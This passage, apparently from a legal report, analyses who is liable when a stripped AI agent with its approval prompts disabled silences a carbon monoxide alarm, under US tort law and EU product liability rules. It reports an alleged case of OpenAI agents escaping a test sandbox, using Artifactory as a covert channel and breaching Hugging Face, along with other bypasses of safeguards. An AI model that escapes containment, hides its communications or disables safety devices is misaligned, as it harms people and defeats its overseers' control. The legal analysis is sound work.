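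If approval had been off from the start, as it is in OpenClaw, the landlord might never have made a decision about it. The tenant's alternative design would then be the same program with one setting changed. Against OpenClaw, she could point to the "cautious" preset and to *Safer Than YOLO*, where the maintainers said they would consider making automatic review "the safer default for more users". The federal rules of evidence bar plaintiffs from using precautions taken after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, so the maintainers could change the default after hers without much fear, but the rule does not protect their earlier statements.

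The maintainers could answer that they designed the default for trusted machines and that people approve most prompts without thinking. They would have more trouble arguing that they relied on the model's refusals to catch dangerous commands. Their own *Security trust model* tells users to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage if that happens.

She would still have to prove causation. If the landlord would have turned approval off anyway, a better default would have made no difference. Anthropic's figures on bypassed sessions suggest that most Claude Code users leave a protective default in place, which helps her case a little. She would also need to show that an approval prompt would have appeared. OpenClaw's command approvals cover commands run on a computer, so an agent that reached the alarm through a different kind of tool might not have triggered a prompt.

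If a framework ships without an approval step, its maintainers' responsibility depends largely on the intended user. A bare library that programmers use to build their own agents resembles a sound component, and the programmer who turns it into a building manager's assistant is the obvious person to add approval. A finished application for landlords is much harder to defend, because competing applications include an approval step, which is evidence that one is feasible. Its maintainers also could not blame the landlord for removing the step, since the application never had one.

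In the hypothetical case, the tenant's strict liability claim against the volunteers would almost certainly fail, and her negligence claim would be weak unless the switch came with no useful warning. She would have a stronger case against a foundation that left approval off by default, and an even stronger case against a company that sold the same design.

### Liability without income or control

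Maintainers have a serious objection to this. They earn nothing from the landlord, cannot see what he does with their code, and cannot recall his copy. They told him truthfully what the switch did. If they can be sued for that, some will abandon their projects and others will stop documenting the option. Users who want no prompts could still get a version from someone who left out the approval step, since the licence lets anyone modify the code, so the public would lose a free tool and be no safer.

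This argument is persuasive against strict liability and against suing individual volunteers. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability partly because it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity gives to other people. Free software is an example, since its developers collect almost none of the value it creates.

This argument is less persuasive against a negligence claim over a default. The maintainers do not control the landlord, but they control what their program does before he changes any settings and what it tells him when he changes one. Improving either costs very little, so their lack of income is a poor excuse for not doing it. A maintainer who leaves approval on by default and explains the switch clearly will usually have been careful enough, so liability need not discourage honest documentation. OpenClaw's maintainers say they want to protect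 people without taking away the operator's choice, but the tenant is not the operator and had no say in the settings.

A judgment against a foundation may still be worth little if the foundation has few assets. Its donors are not liable merely for giving it money. But if a donor's employee made the careless design decision as part of his job, the tenant could try to hold the donor liable as his employer.

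## What is the person who removes the safeguards liable for?

The model developer and the framework's maintainers can both blame whoever removed a safeguard. That could be a user who strips an agent and runs it, a user who runs a copy somebody else stripped, a person who publishes stripped copies, or the seller of a stripping tool or service. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent, partly because the developer and the user both shape what a model does. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Many claims against users, however, can be brought under existing law.

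### Users who run a stripped agent

American tort law does not treat removing an AI agent's safeguards as wrongful in itself. People do it to study a model's dangers, to write crime fiction, or because the original model kept refusing harmless requests. Whether a user was careless depends mainly on what he then lets the agent do. The same stripped model endangers a whole building if it has the password to the carbon monoxide alarm, but almost nobody if it only drafts letters on an offline laptop.

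A landlord must take reasonable care of the safety equipment he controls, and many states require carbon monoxide alarms in rented homes. Many courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence without further proof. Courts also commonly hold that a landlord keeps such duties even when he delegates the work. If he had hired an electrician who carelessly disconnected the alarm, he might still be liable, so he is unlikely to be treated better for using software instead.

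An employer's liability for employees does not extend to the software, though, because the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law does not recognise a computer program as an agent. The tenant would therefore normally have to prove that the landlord himself was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the software. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. That is a serious problem when the user kept every safeguard on, but a user who removed two of them can seldom say he took reasonable care.

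The tenant must prove that a reasonable person in the landlord's position would have seen the danger, but not that the landlord himself knew the agent might touch the alarm. If he did know of the danger and left the agent running, perhaps after watching it disable another device, a jury could find him reckless, and in most states it could then add punitive damages.

If the landlord downloaded a copy that a stranger had stripped, the fact that he didn't remove the refusals himself helps him only if he had no reason to know they were gone. Publishers often give such copies labels like "uncensored", and a landlord who chose a file with that label is in nearly the same position as one who ran the stripping tool himself. If the publisher passed the file off as the original, a jury would have to consider whether the landlord should have checked its source. In either case, he turned off the approval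 prompts himself, and the tenant can rely on that alone if she proves that doing so was careless and that a prompt would have prevented the harm to her.

Running the altered agent does not make the landlord a manufacturer, because he rents out flats and does not distribute software. He could become one if he began selling the agent to other landlords. The heating supplier can sue him under their contract, and may not have to prove carelessness if he broke the contract's terms on using the ordering system.

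### Publishers of stripped models

Someone who strips a model's safeguards and posts it online has no modification defence if the landlord runs that copy unchanged. The tenant would also find it much easier to name a safer design than in a claim against the original developer, which would require a model whose refusals survive deliberate removal. Nobody has shown how to build one. In a claim against the publisher, she can name the original model, which was available and would have refused to disable the alarm. The publisher would reply that its users wanted a model without refusals, so the original was a different product.

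The plaintiff must first show that strict liability applies to the publisher. Under the 1998 restatement, a business that sells remanufactured goods is liable for their defects much as it would be for defects in new ones. By analogy, a company that sells models without their safeguards could count as the manufacturer of the altered version. A hobbyist who posts weights for free almost certainly would not. Publishers who charge for early access, or who use free models to attract customers to a paid service, fall between these two cases.

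A hobbyist can still be negligent, but usually knows nothing about the people who download the file. Under *negligent entrustment*, a person who lends a car to a known drunk can be liable for the crash because the lender knew the borrower was a risk. The publisher had no such knowledge of the landlord. The tenant would have to argue that it was careless to offer the model to everyone, or to promote it for running agents without warning that it would no longer refuse dangerous actions. Her case would be stronger if the publisher had tested the model with tools and seen it do something similar.

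She might not find out who the publisher is. The site that hosts the file is easier to identify, but it would invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields websites from many claims over material other people post. It is unclear how courts would apply that law to model weights. The publisher would have a harder time invoking it because the publisher made the altered version.

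### Sellers of stripping tools and services

A tool that removes refusals does what its seller promised, so the tenant would struggle to call it defective. Selling the tool also does not make the seller the manufacturer of every model that customers alter with it. She could argue that selling it was careless, or that the seller knowingly helped somebody commit a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use services open to everyone. The Court was interpreting a terrorism statute, but it drew on general tort principles, and a seller with thousands of anonymous users would cite the case. A seller who coached a customer through a plan the seller knew was harmful would be in a much weaker position.

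A service that removes safeguards for customers usually knows more about them. Suppose a consultant removes the model's safeguards for the landlord and connects the model to the building's devices, knowing that the agent will control an alarm and that people sleep there. A court probably would not hold the consultant strictly liable, but it could find that the consultant owed the tenants a duty of care, just as a mechanic who works on a car's brakes owes some care to other people on the road.

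An AI provider, rather than an injured person, brought the best-known case against people who sold a way around AI safeguards. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* names four people, along with unidentified defendants, and accuses them of misusing its Azure OpenAI Service to generate images, including nonconsensual intimate pictures of celebrities. According to Microsoft, the group used login keys stolen from customers to reach the service, bypassed its safeguards, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden images.

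Microsoft sued for damages and an injunction under federal laws against hacking, circumventing digital locks, trademark abuse and racketeering, and added state-law claims that included trespass. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Both orders came before any ruling on liability. Microsoft would have trouble collecting any damages it won, because it traced the four named defendants to Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

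The case does little to help the tenant. Microsoft's strongest facts were the stolen keys and the intrusion into its servers. Someone who sells a tool for altering an open-weight model has not broken into anything, because the customer already has the weights.

### Crimes that depend on intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one of the laws Microsoft used, is the main federal hacking statute. It creates crimes and lets some victims sue. In a typical prosecution, the government must prove that the defendant accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded his authorisation, and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why this test is hard to apply to agents. A thief who logs in with a stolen key knows it isn't his, but nobody at an AI company told its agents to break into anyone's systems. Leonard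 Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the Act as it stands. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, likewise writes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and thinks Congress may need to act.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that repeated incidents are closing this gap. The first company whose agents hacked someone could plead ignorance, he told Johnson, but after the second, third or fourth time "we can't say that anymore". His argument is stronger for negligence than for hacking. A careful person who knows that agents sometimes break into computers would take precautions, but could still be unaware that a particular agent is entering a particular computer without permission.

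Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", the reports on OpenAI's summer incidents would read like an indictment with a confession attached. He thinks negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may already apply, but he expects "a lot of confusing case law", according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

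Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston is more pessimistic. He warns that an agent may do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil proposes three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

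On the landlord's facts, Ohm's view fits the tenant's claim, and Weil's comes closer to fitting the supplier's. The landlord's carelessness physically injured the tenant, so ordinary negligence law covers her. The supplier could try to avoid the usual limits on purely financial claims by suing under the hacking statute. Victims with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can sometimes recover the cost of restoring data under that statute. But the claim would probably fail because the landlord had permission to use the ordering system and never meant to damage it. A claim for conversion, the tort of taking or destroying another person's property, would probably fail too, because it also requires an intentional act. Without its contract, the supplier might recover nothing.

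Other crimes require less than intent. In many states, a person who consciously ignores a grave risk to someone's life can be guilty of reckless endangerment, or of manslaughter if the victim dies. A landlord who learned that his AI agent was switching off alarms and let it continue could face such a charge. Prosecutors also have an easier case when people bypass safeguards to produce illegal material, as Chinese prosecutors alleged the developers of the companion app AlienChat did.

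### When the developer leaves its own safeguard off

OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents in the attack Ohm was describing. In July 2026, the agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

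Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit alleges in its complaint that OpenAI tested an internal model's hacking abilities "without the production classifiers", the filters meant to stop models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no route to the internet and access only to an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory.

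According to LASST, that barrier failed in stages. The agents turned Artifactory into a secret message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and gained administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline on 5 July but restarted the tests two days later, and the agents soon built another message board. On 10 and 11 July they used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part.

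Leaving the filters off does not prove OpenAI was careless. It had a sensible reason, since a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. The restart in July may be stronger evidence of carelessness. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control without proper safeguards. If the company understood by 5 July how the agents had used Artifactory, it resumed a dangerous test knowing that its main remaining barrier had failed.

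LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. It wants injunctions and legal fees, not damages. A California statute bars OpenAI from blaming the AI's autonomy, but LASST must still prove that the company acted knowingly, so it faces much the same difficulty as a federal prosecutor. It must also show a loss of its own, and cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

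In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the same attack on grounds that depend less on intent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI protects its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during experiments and training, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of gains and $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The company objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces.

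### When the user is also the victim

Suppose the landlord lives in the building and the gas poisons him instead of the tenant. He might sue the publisher of the stripped model, but his own carelessness would count against him. Most states reduce a victim's award by his share of the fault, and many give him nothing if he was mostly to blame. A few, including Maryland, generally bar a negligence claim if the victim was careless at all.

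The landlord's fault does not reduce the damages the tenant is entitled to, because these rules concern the claimant's own carelessness and the tenant had no control over the agent. It can still affect how much she collects from each defendant. For example, her loss might be $1 million, made up of $600,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $400,000 for pain. A jury might find the landlord and the publisher negligent and put 70% of the fault on the landlord and 30% on the publisher.

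| State | If the landlord is the victim, he can collect from the publisher | If the tenant is the victim, she can collect from the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| California | $300,000 | Up to $720,000 |
| Florida | Nothing | $300,000 |
| Maryland | Nothing | Up to $1 million |

In Florida the tenant has to get the other $700,000 from her landlord. In California the publisher is liable for all her bills and lost wages but only 30% of the damages for pain. Maryland applies joint and several liability to the whole award, and a publisher who paid it could then seek contribution from the landlord.

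### Broken licences and indemnity clauses

Removing a model's safeguards may also breach its developer's licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, the model the Financial Times stripped, incorporates a policy against removing safety measures. Meta could terminate the licence of a user who breaks this policy or sue for breach of contract. It might also claim copyright infringement, though it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights produced by training. OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which doesn't ban removing safety measures, so a user who deletes OpenClaw's approval step does not breach it.

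The tenant cannot sue the landlord for breaking his licence with the developer. She could offer the breach as evidence that he ignored a precaution, but a company's private rules do not set the legal standard of care.

An *indemnity clause*, a promise to cover another party's liability to outsiders, may be a greater risk to the landlord. Llama 3.3's licence requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims related to their use or distribution of the model. If the landlord had accepted similar terms and the tenant sued the developer, the developer could demand reimbursement from him.

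The landlord could contest the indemnity in several ways. If he got the model from a stranger, he may never have agreed to the licence, although Llama's requires people who redistribute the model to include a copy of it. Many courts also won't apply an indemnity to the developer's own negligence unless the clause clearly covers it. These arguments concern only the landlord and the developer, so the tenant can still collect from a liable developer. If the landlord cannot pay, the developer bears the loss itself.

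Depending on its wording, an indemnity could require the landlord to pay the developer's legal fees even if the tenant's claim against the developer fails, as her design claim probably would. His insurer might refuse to cover those fees, because liability policies often exclude obligations that a policyholder took on by contract.

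## How does European Union law divide responsibility?

The European Union's product liability law explicitly covers software, whereas American judges have to apply rules about machines such as forklifts and meat grinders to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet.

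A directive works through national laws, which the member states had to have in force by the same date. Germany's parliament passed its law in October 2026, the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Other countries are late. Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A tenant in a late country can't sue a company under the Directive itself, because directives alone do not bind private parties. Her court would have to interpret the old national law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows.

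The cut-off date also matters for models that are already public. For physical goods, EU law counts each unit separately, so a toaster sold in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design is ten years old. It is unclear whether a file published in 2025 and downloaded in 2027 counts as a new unit. If it doesn't, the original developer is still covered by the 1985 directive, under which it is disputed whether software is a product. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so the new rules apply to someone who strips the safety features from an old model in 2027.

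### Which losses count

Article 4 lists software as a product, and the recitals, which explain the articles, say that software counts whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. They exclude mere information, such as an e-book or source code. A developer would have a weak argument that model weights are also just information, a long list of numbers. The recitals name AI systems as software and say the danger of software comes from running it, which is how the landlord's model did its damage.

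Only natural persons can claim. Under Article 6, they can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. The poisoned tenant can therefore claim her medical bills and lost income, and compensation for pain if her national law provides it. National law cannot cap the total.

If the heating supplier is a company, it cannot claim compensation under the Directive. Even a sole trader's claim would probably fail, because the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes and does not cover purely financial loss. If the agent had instead deleted the tenant's family photographs and she had no backup, she could have claimed the cost of restoring them.

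### When is the original model defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't matter that the landlord wanted a model that refused nothing. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use.

The recitals can be read either way on whether stripping safety features is a foreseeable use. One recital extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behaviour of children. Deliberately removing a safeguard resembles neither example. Another recital, on proof, includes uses that result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and stripping a model is often lawful and always predictable. Warnings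 help the developer less than they would in Maryland, because under EU law a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Unlike plaintiffs in many American states, the tenant does not have to describe a reasonable alternative design under the Directive's text. The company can still argue that the public cannot expect refusals that nobody knows how to build, and a court would probably take that argument seriously. But the company could not use the Directive's separate defence about the state of science, which covers only defects that nobody could have *discovered* at the time. Developers have long known that people can strip refusals.

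The company's main defence would be Article 11(1)(c), which protects a manufacturer that shows the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose testing this by having an expert run the same instructions through the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful result, the modifier is liable. If the original model produces it too, the original developer is liable. If both contributed, both may have to pay.

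This test is useful for accidents. It would show, for example, whether a property company's retraining caused a dangerous answer. It works less well when users strip safety features, because it can only detect defects in what the original model does. The tenant's complaint is that the original model's refusals were too easy to remove, and running that model can't show this. Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse. A court therefore can't rely on the test alone, but if it finds the original model safe, it will need a good reason to call it defective anyway. As in New Jersey, most developers of ordinary open-weight models would probably win on this point.

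The tenant may have an easier claim against the manufacturer of the carbon monoxide alarm. When a product is meant to prevent harm, Article 7 requires courts to consider any failure to do so, along with the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The claim is plausible if any program with the right password can silence the alarm without anyone in the flat noticing.

### Who made the stripped model?

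Article 8(2) makes a modifier liable as a manufacturer if the modification is substantial, it happens outside the original manufacturer's control, and the modifier then supplies the product commercially or puts it into service. Each of these conditions is hard to apply when the product is a set of open weights.

Under Article 4(18), product safety law decides whether a change is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not "foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment", and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Removing refusals clearly increases the risk. But a careful developer will have predicted the removal in its risk assessment, as OpenAI did when it tested harmful retraining on gpt-oss. The person who removed the refusals could then use the developer's assessment to argue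 that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial.

A court should reject that reading. The condition makes sense for changes that a manufacturer has planned for, such as an upgrade, but not for dangers it has merely predicted. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), supports this view because it uses the word *vorgesehen* (provided for or planned) rather than *vorhergesehen* (predicted).

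A modification counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and the manufacturer then cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose later. Many open-weight licences let anyone modify the model. The tenant could argue that a company with such a licence consented to the stripping, and that the company, not the stripper, is therefore responsible for the altered copy. The German bill makes this argument easier to state, because it covers only modifiers who act without the manufacturer's consent (*ohne Einverständnis*).

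The company would reply that permission to adapt a model is not consent to every dangerous adaptation. The recitals support this argument by analogy, since they provide that a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of another component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A licence that forbids removing safeguards would greatly strengthen the argument. Such a clause could decide a European case, though it hardly matters to an American tenant. A provider that lets customers retrain a closed model through its own service has a weaker argument because it carries out the modification itself.

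The last condition separates the landlord who stripped the model himself from the one who downloaded a stripped copy. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. Renting out flats is probably a commercial activity. The original model was already on the market, but under the recitals a substantially modified product counts as new, so the landlord who altered it would be its first user. He could then be strictly liable as a manufacturer, which is very unlikely in the United States. The landlord who downloaded the copy modified nothing, so he would not become a manufacturer this way. Januschewsky likewise thinks that a business does not become a manufacturer by using AI internally.

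| Who removed the refusals | Who is probably the manufacturer of the altered model |
|---|---|
| The landlord, for his rental business | The landlord |
| A company that supplies stripped models as part of its business | That company |
| A hobbyist who posts the copy for free | Nobody, unless the original developer consented to the change |
| The landlord, through a closed model provider's retraining service | The provider |

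The original developer can still be liable in every row for a defect the model had at release. The Directive probably does not cover the framework's volunteers, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Turning off the framework's approval setting would not make the landlord a manufacturer, since he used the software as supplied.

If the developer is based outside the EU, the tenant can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. If someone downloads the weights directly from a foreign server, there may be no importer.

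### Proof

The tenant must still prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Under the recitals, this includes documents that the defendant has to compile to meet the order. She could ask for the developer's risk assessment, its tests of how easily users could remove the refusals, and records of any decision not to run such tests. If the developer fails to comply with a disclosure order, the court must presume that the product was defective.

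A court must also presume that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it fails to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

The most important presumption for AI covers cases that are too technically complex for the claimant to prove in the ordinary way. She then needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, without having to explain how the model works or why that makes proof difficult. Hacker and Holweg call this a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof". That overstates it, because she still has to show likelihood, the defendant can rebut the presumption, and the European Parliament and Council write in the recitals that they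 wanted to avoid a reversal.

These rules would help her more against a closed model than an open one. Any expert can download an open model's original weights and test them, so it's harder for her to claim excessive difficulty in proving her case. The presumptions also cover only facts, so a judge would still have to decide how easy a refusal can be to remove before the public is entitled to complain. She may also have trouble getting the agent's logs. If the landlord is not a manufacturer, he is not a defendant under the Directive, and national procedure determines whether she can see what is on his computer.

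### Paying for somebody else's share

If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim if the product was also defective. In the earlier example of a $1 million loss, a Florida publisher that was 30% at fault owed the tenant $300,000. A publisher liable under the Directive would owe her the full amount, however careless her landlord had been, but could then try to recover part of it from him. The German bill divides responsibility among liable parties mainly by how much each contributed to the damage.

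A victim's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the award, so a landlord who poisoned himself might get little or nothing. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to reduce its liability to the victim, so an "as is" clause in a software licence would not protect it even against a user who had accepted the clause, provided that the Directive covered the software and the user's loss.

This makes the finding of a defect very important. An American jury that is unsure about a developer can assign it 5% of the fault, as the jury did with the maker of Liriano's meat grinder. Under the Directive, a developer whose model is only slightly defective, but enough to count in law, may have to pay all the damages, especially if the landlord has no money. Judges may therefore be more reluctant to find a defect.

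### The AI Act and the one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act is a separate law that sets safety duties rather than compensation rules. Most of those duties fall on *providers*, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market. Under Article 25, another business becomes the provider of a *high-risk* system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Screening job applicants is one high-risk use. An agent that manages one small block of flats probably isn't high-risk, even though it has access to an alarm.

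Article 25 does not mention people who modify a *general-purpose model*, one that can do many different tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission had proposed this threshold in a consultation earlier that year.

Llama 3.3, which the Financial Times stripped in under ten minutes, shows how far stripping falls below that line. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

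6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the newspaper had used a powerful data-centre chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip would have performed 6 × 10¹⁷ operations in ten minutes, about one part in 3.5 million of the threshold. The chip would have to run for more than 66 years to reach the threshold.

Retraining a model to remove its refusals takes more computation, but still far less than the compute rule requires. Ten passes through a thousand harmful examples of a thousand tokens each would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the required amount. Under the compute rule alone, nobody who strips safety features from a large model in any of the usual ways will become its provider.

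The rule is meant to let organisations work out their duties in advance without paying for a risk study. A hospital that teaches a model its terminology, for example, can tell that it has no new duties. But the computing power used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that retrains a powerful model on hate speech. If computing power were the only test, the organisation would have no duties as a model provider, and the original developer would have no duties over a change it did not make.

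### A test that also looks at risk

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add *consequence scanning*, a structured review of who a change could affect and how. A modifier would become a provider by exceeding the threshold or by adding a major risk. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally make the modifier a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. Hacker and Holweg classify removing refusals by changing a model's parameters as typically a substantial modification, however little computing it takes.

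The legal argument for this is weaker than the policy argument. Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, so Hacker and Holweg have to extend it by analogy. They rely on a recital that limits a modifier's duties to the modification, which would make little sense if modifiers could never have duties. They accept that other readings are possible and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A small firm might also struggle to judge whether it has added a "major" risk, though this objection carries little weight when the purpose of the change is to remove a safeguard.

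They also want both laws to use one definition of substantial modification, so that a new provider under the AI Act would automatically be a new manufacturer under the Directive if it met the Directive's other conditions. They start from Article 4(18) of the Directive, which refers to product safety law. The general EU regulation on product safety has its own definition, but they would let the AI Act's prevail because they regard the Act as the more specific law. Otherwise, they argue, the same change could count as substantial in an AI system built into a consumer product but not in one sold separately.

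A single definition would help businesses by making the law consistent, but adopting it without the risk review could badly hurt victims such as the tenant. If a court then used the Commission's compute threshold as the test, no ordinary user who strips safety features would count as a manufacturer, and the Directive's rule on modifiers would be useless in the cases where it is needed most.

The two laws also have good reason to differ. A regulator has to tell thousands of businesses in advance who must write documentation, so it needs a threshold they can check themselves. A court deciding who pays doesn't need one, because it already knows what the altered model did. The AI Act's definition also fits the landlord's model poorly, because it refers to an assessment that only high-risk systems undergo. A court could reasonably conclude that the Act sets no threshold for such a model and use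 the Directive's own test of changed performance and increased risk.

### What fault law still has to cover

The Directive leaves national claims for carelessness intact. The tenant needs such a claim against a landlord who downloaded a stripped copy, and against a hobbyist who published it for free. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and created a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Hacker and Holweg think the withdrawal left a significant gap and want the proposal revived, because a claimant under national law usually has to prove fault herself, and that may be impossible when several companies contributed to an AI system.

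The gap matters less in a claim against the landlord. The tenant doesn't have to explain how the model works to prove that the landlord turned off approval and gave a stripped model control of a safety device. In Germany, she can also sue under her lease, and a party that breaches a contract must show that it was not at fault. The supplier can use the same rule under its own contract, so the landlord may have to pay for the deleted records even though no manufacturer does.

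In a claim against the hobbyist, she would have to show what a careful publisher would have done. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to people who modify and publish generative models. A hobbyist who learned that his model was disabling alarms could at least take the file down or add a warning. But a duty that arises only once he knows of the problem would not help a tenant whose injury was the first to be reported.

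She might also rely on a breach of the AI Act, because German law allows damages when somebody breaks a statute meant to protect individuals. The Court of Justice looks at whether the particular provision protects the individual's interests, and a duty to keep technical documentation protects a tenant much less directly than a duty to keep her alarm working. Hacker and Holweg are therefore too confident when they argue that the Act clearly qualifies because it aims to protect health and safety. Her claim for breach of the Act would also fail if the hobbyist was never a provider, which is the result under the Commission's threshold.

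## What do the open-source exemptions exempt?

A hobbyist who gives away a model stripped of its safety features is exempt from strict liability in the European Union because Article 2(2) of the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that is "developed or supplied" non-commercially. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for software and connected devices, also have open-source exemptions. inno3's *Open Source and AI* notes that the three laws use different criteria, so the consequences for the same maintainer differ between them. Only the Directive determines who compensates an injured person. The other two create duties that regulators enforce, though those duties can affect whom a victim can sue and what she can prove.

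### When is free software commercial?

Under the recitals, the Directive applies whenever somebody supplies software for a price, so how the defendant supplied the software matters more than who wrote it. This rules out a literal reading of the word "or" in Article 2(2), which would exempt a company that sold software written by volunteers.

Supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity. The European Parliament and Council give the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign, which still have an "economic or business character". They also count supplying software in exchange for personal data as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free framework that required the landlord to share his messages with advertisers would therefore fall under the Directive. Contributing code to a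 project does not count as supplying the project, and non-profit organisations are "in principle" outside commercial activity.

Suppliers that give software away but earn money from something related are harder to classify. The Cyber Resilience Act uses a similar test, and the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), from March, gives examples. It treats a free VPN app that sells access to extra servers as commercial, but not a free command-line tool whose author offers optional paid training. Asking for donations usually doesn't make software commercial, but an author who provides security updates only to donors is in effect charging a price. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the final guidance published in July treats donations and optional support in much the same way.

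This distinction could decide whether the tenant has a strict liability claim against the company that released the landlord's model. Suppose the company gives the weights away to attract customers to its cloud service. Anyone can run the weights without buying anything, so they resemble the command-line tool. If a court accepted that comparison, the Directive would not apply to the company, and the court would not consider whether the model was defective.

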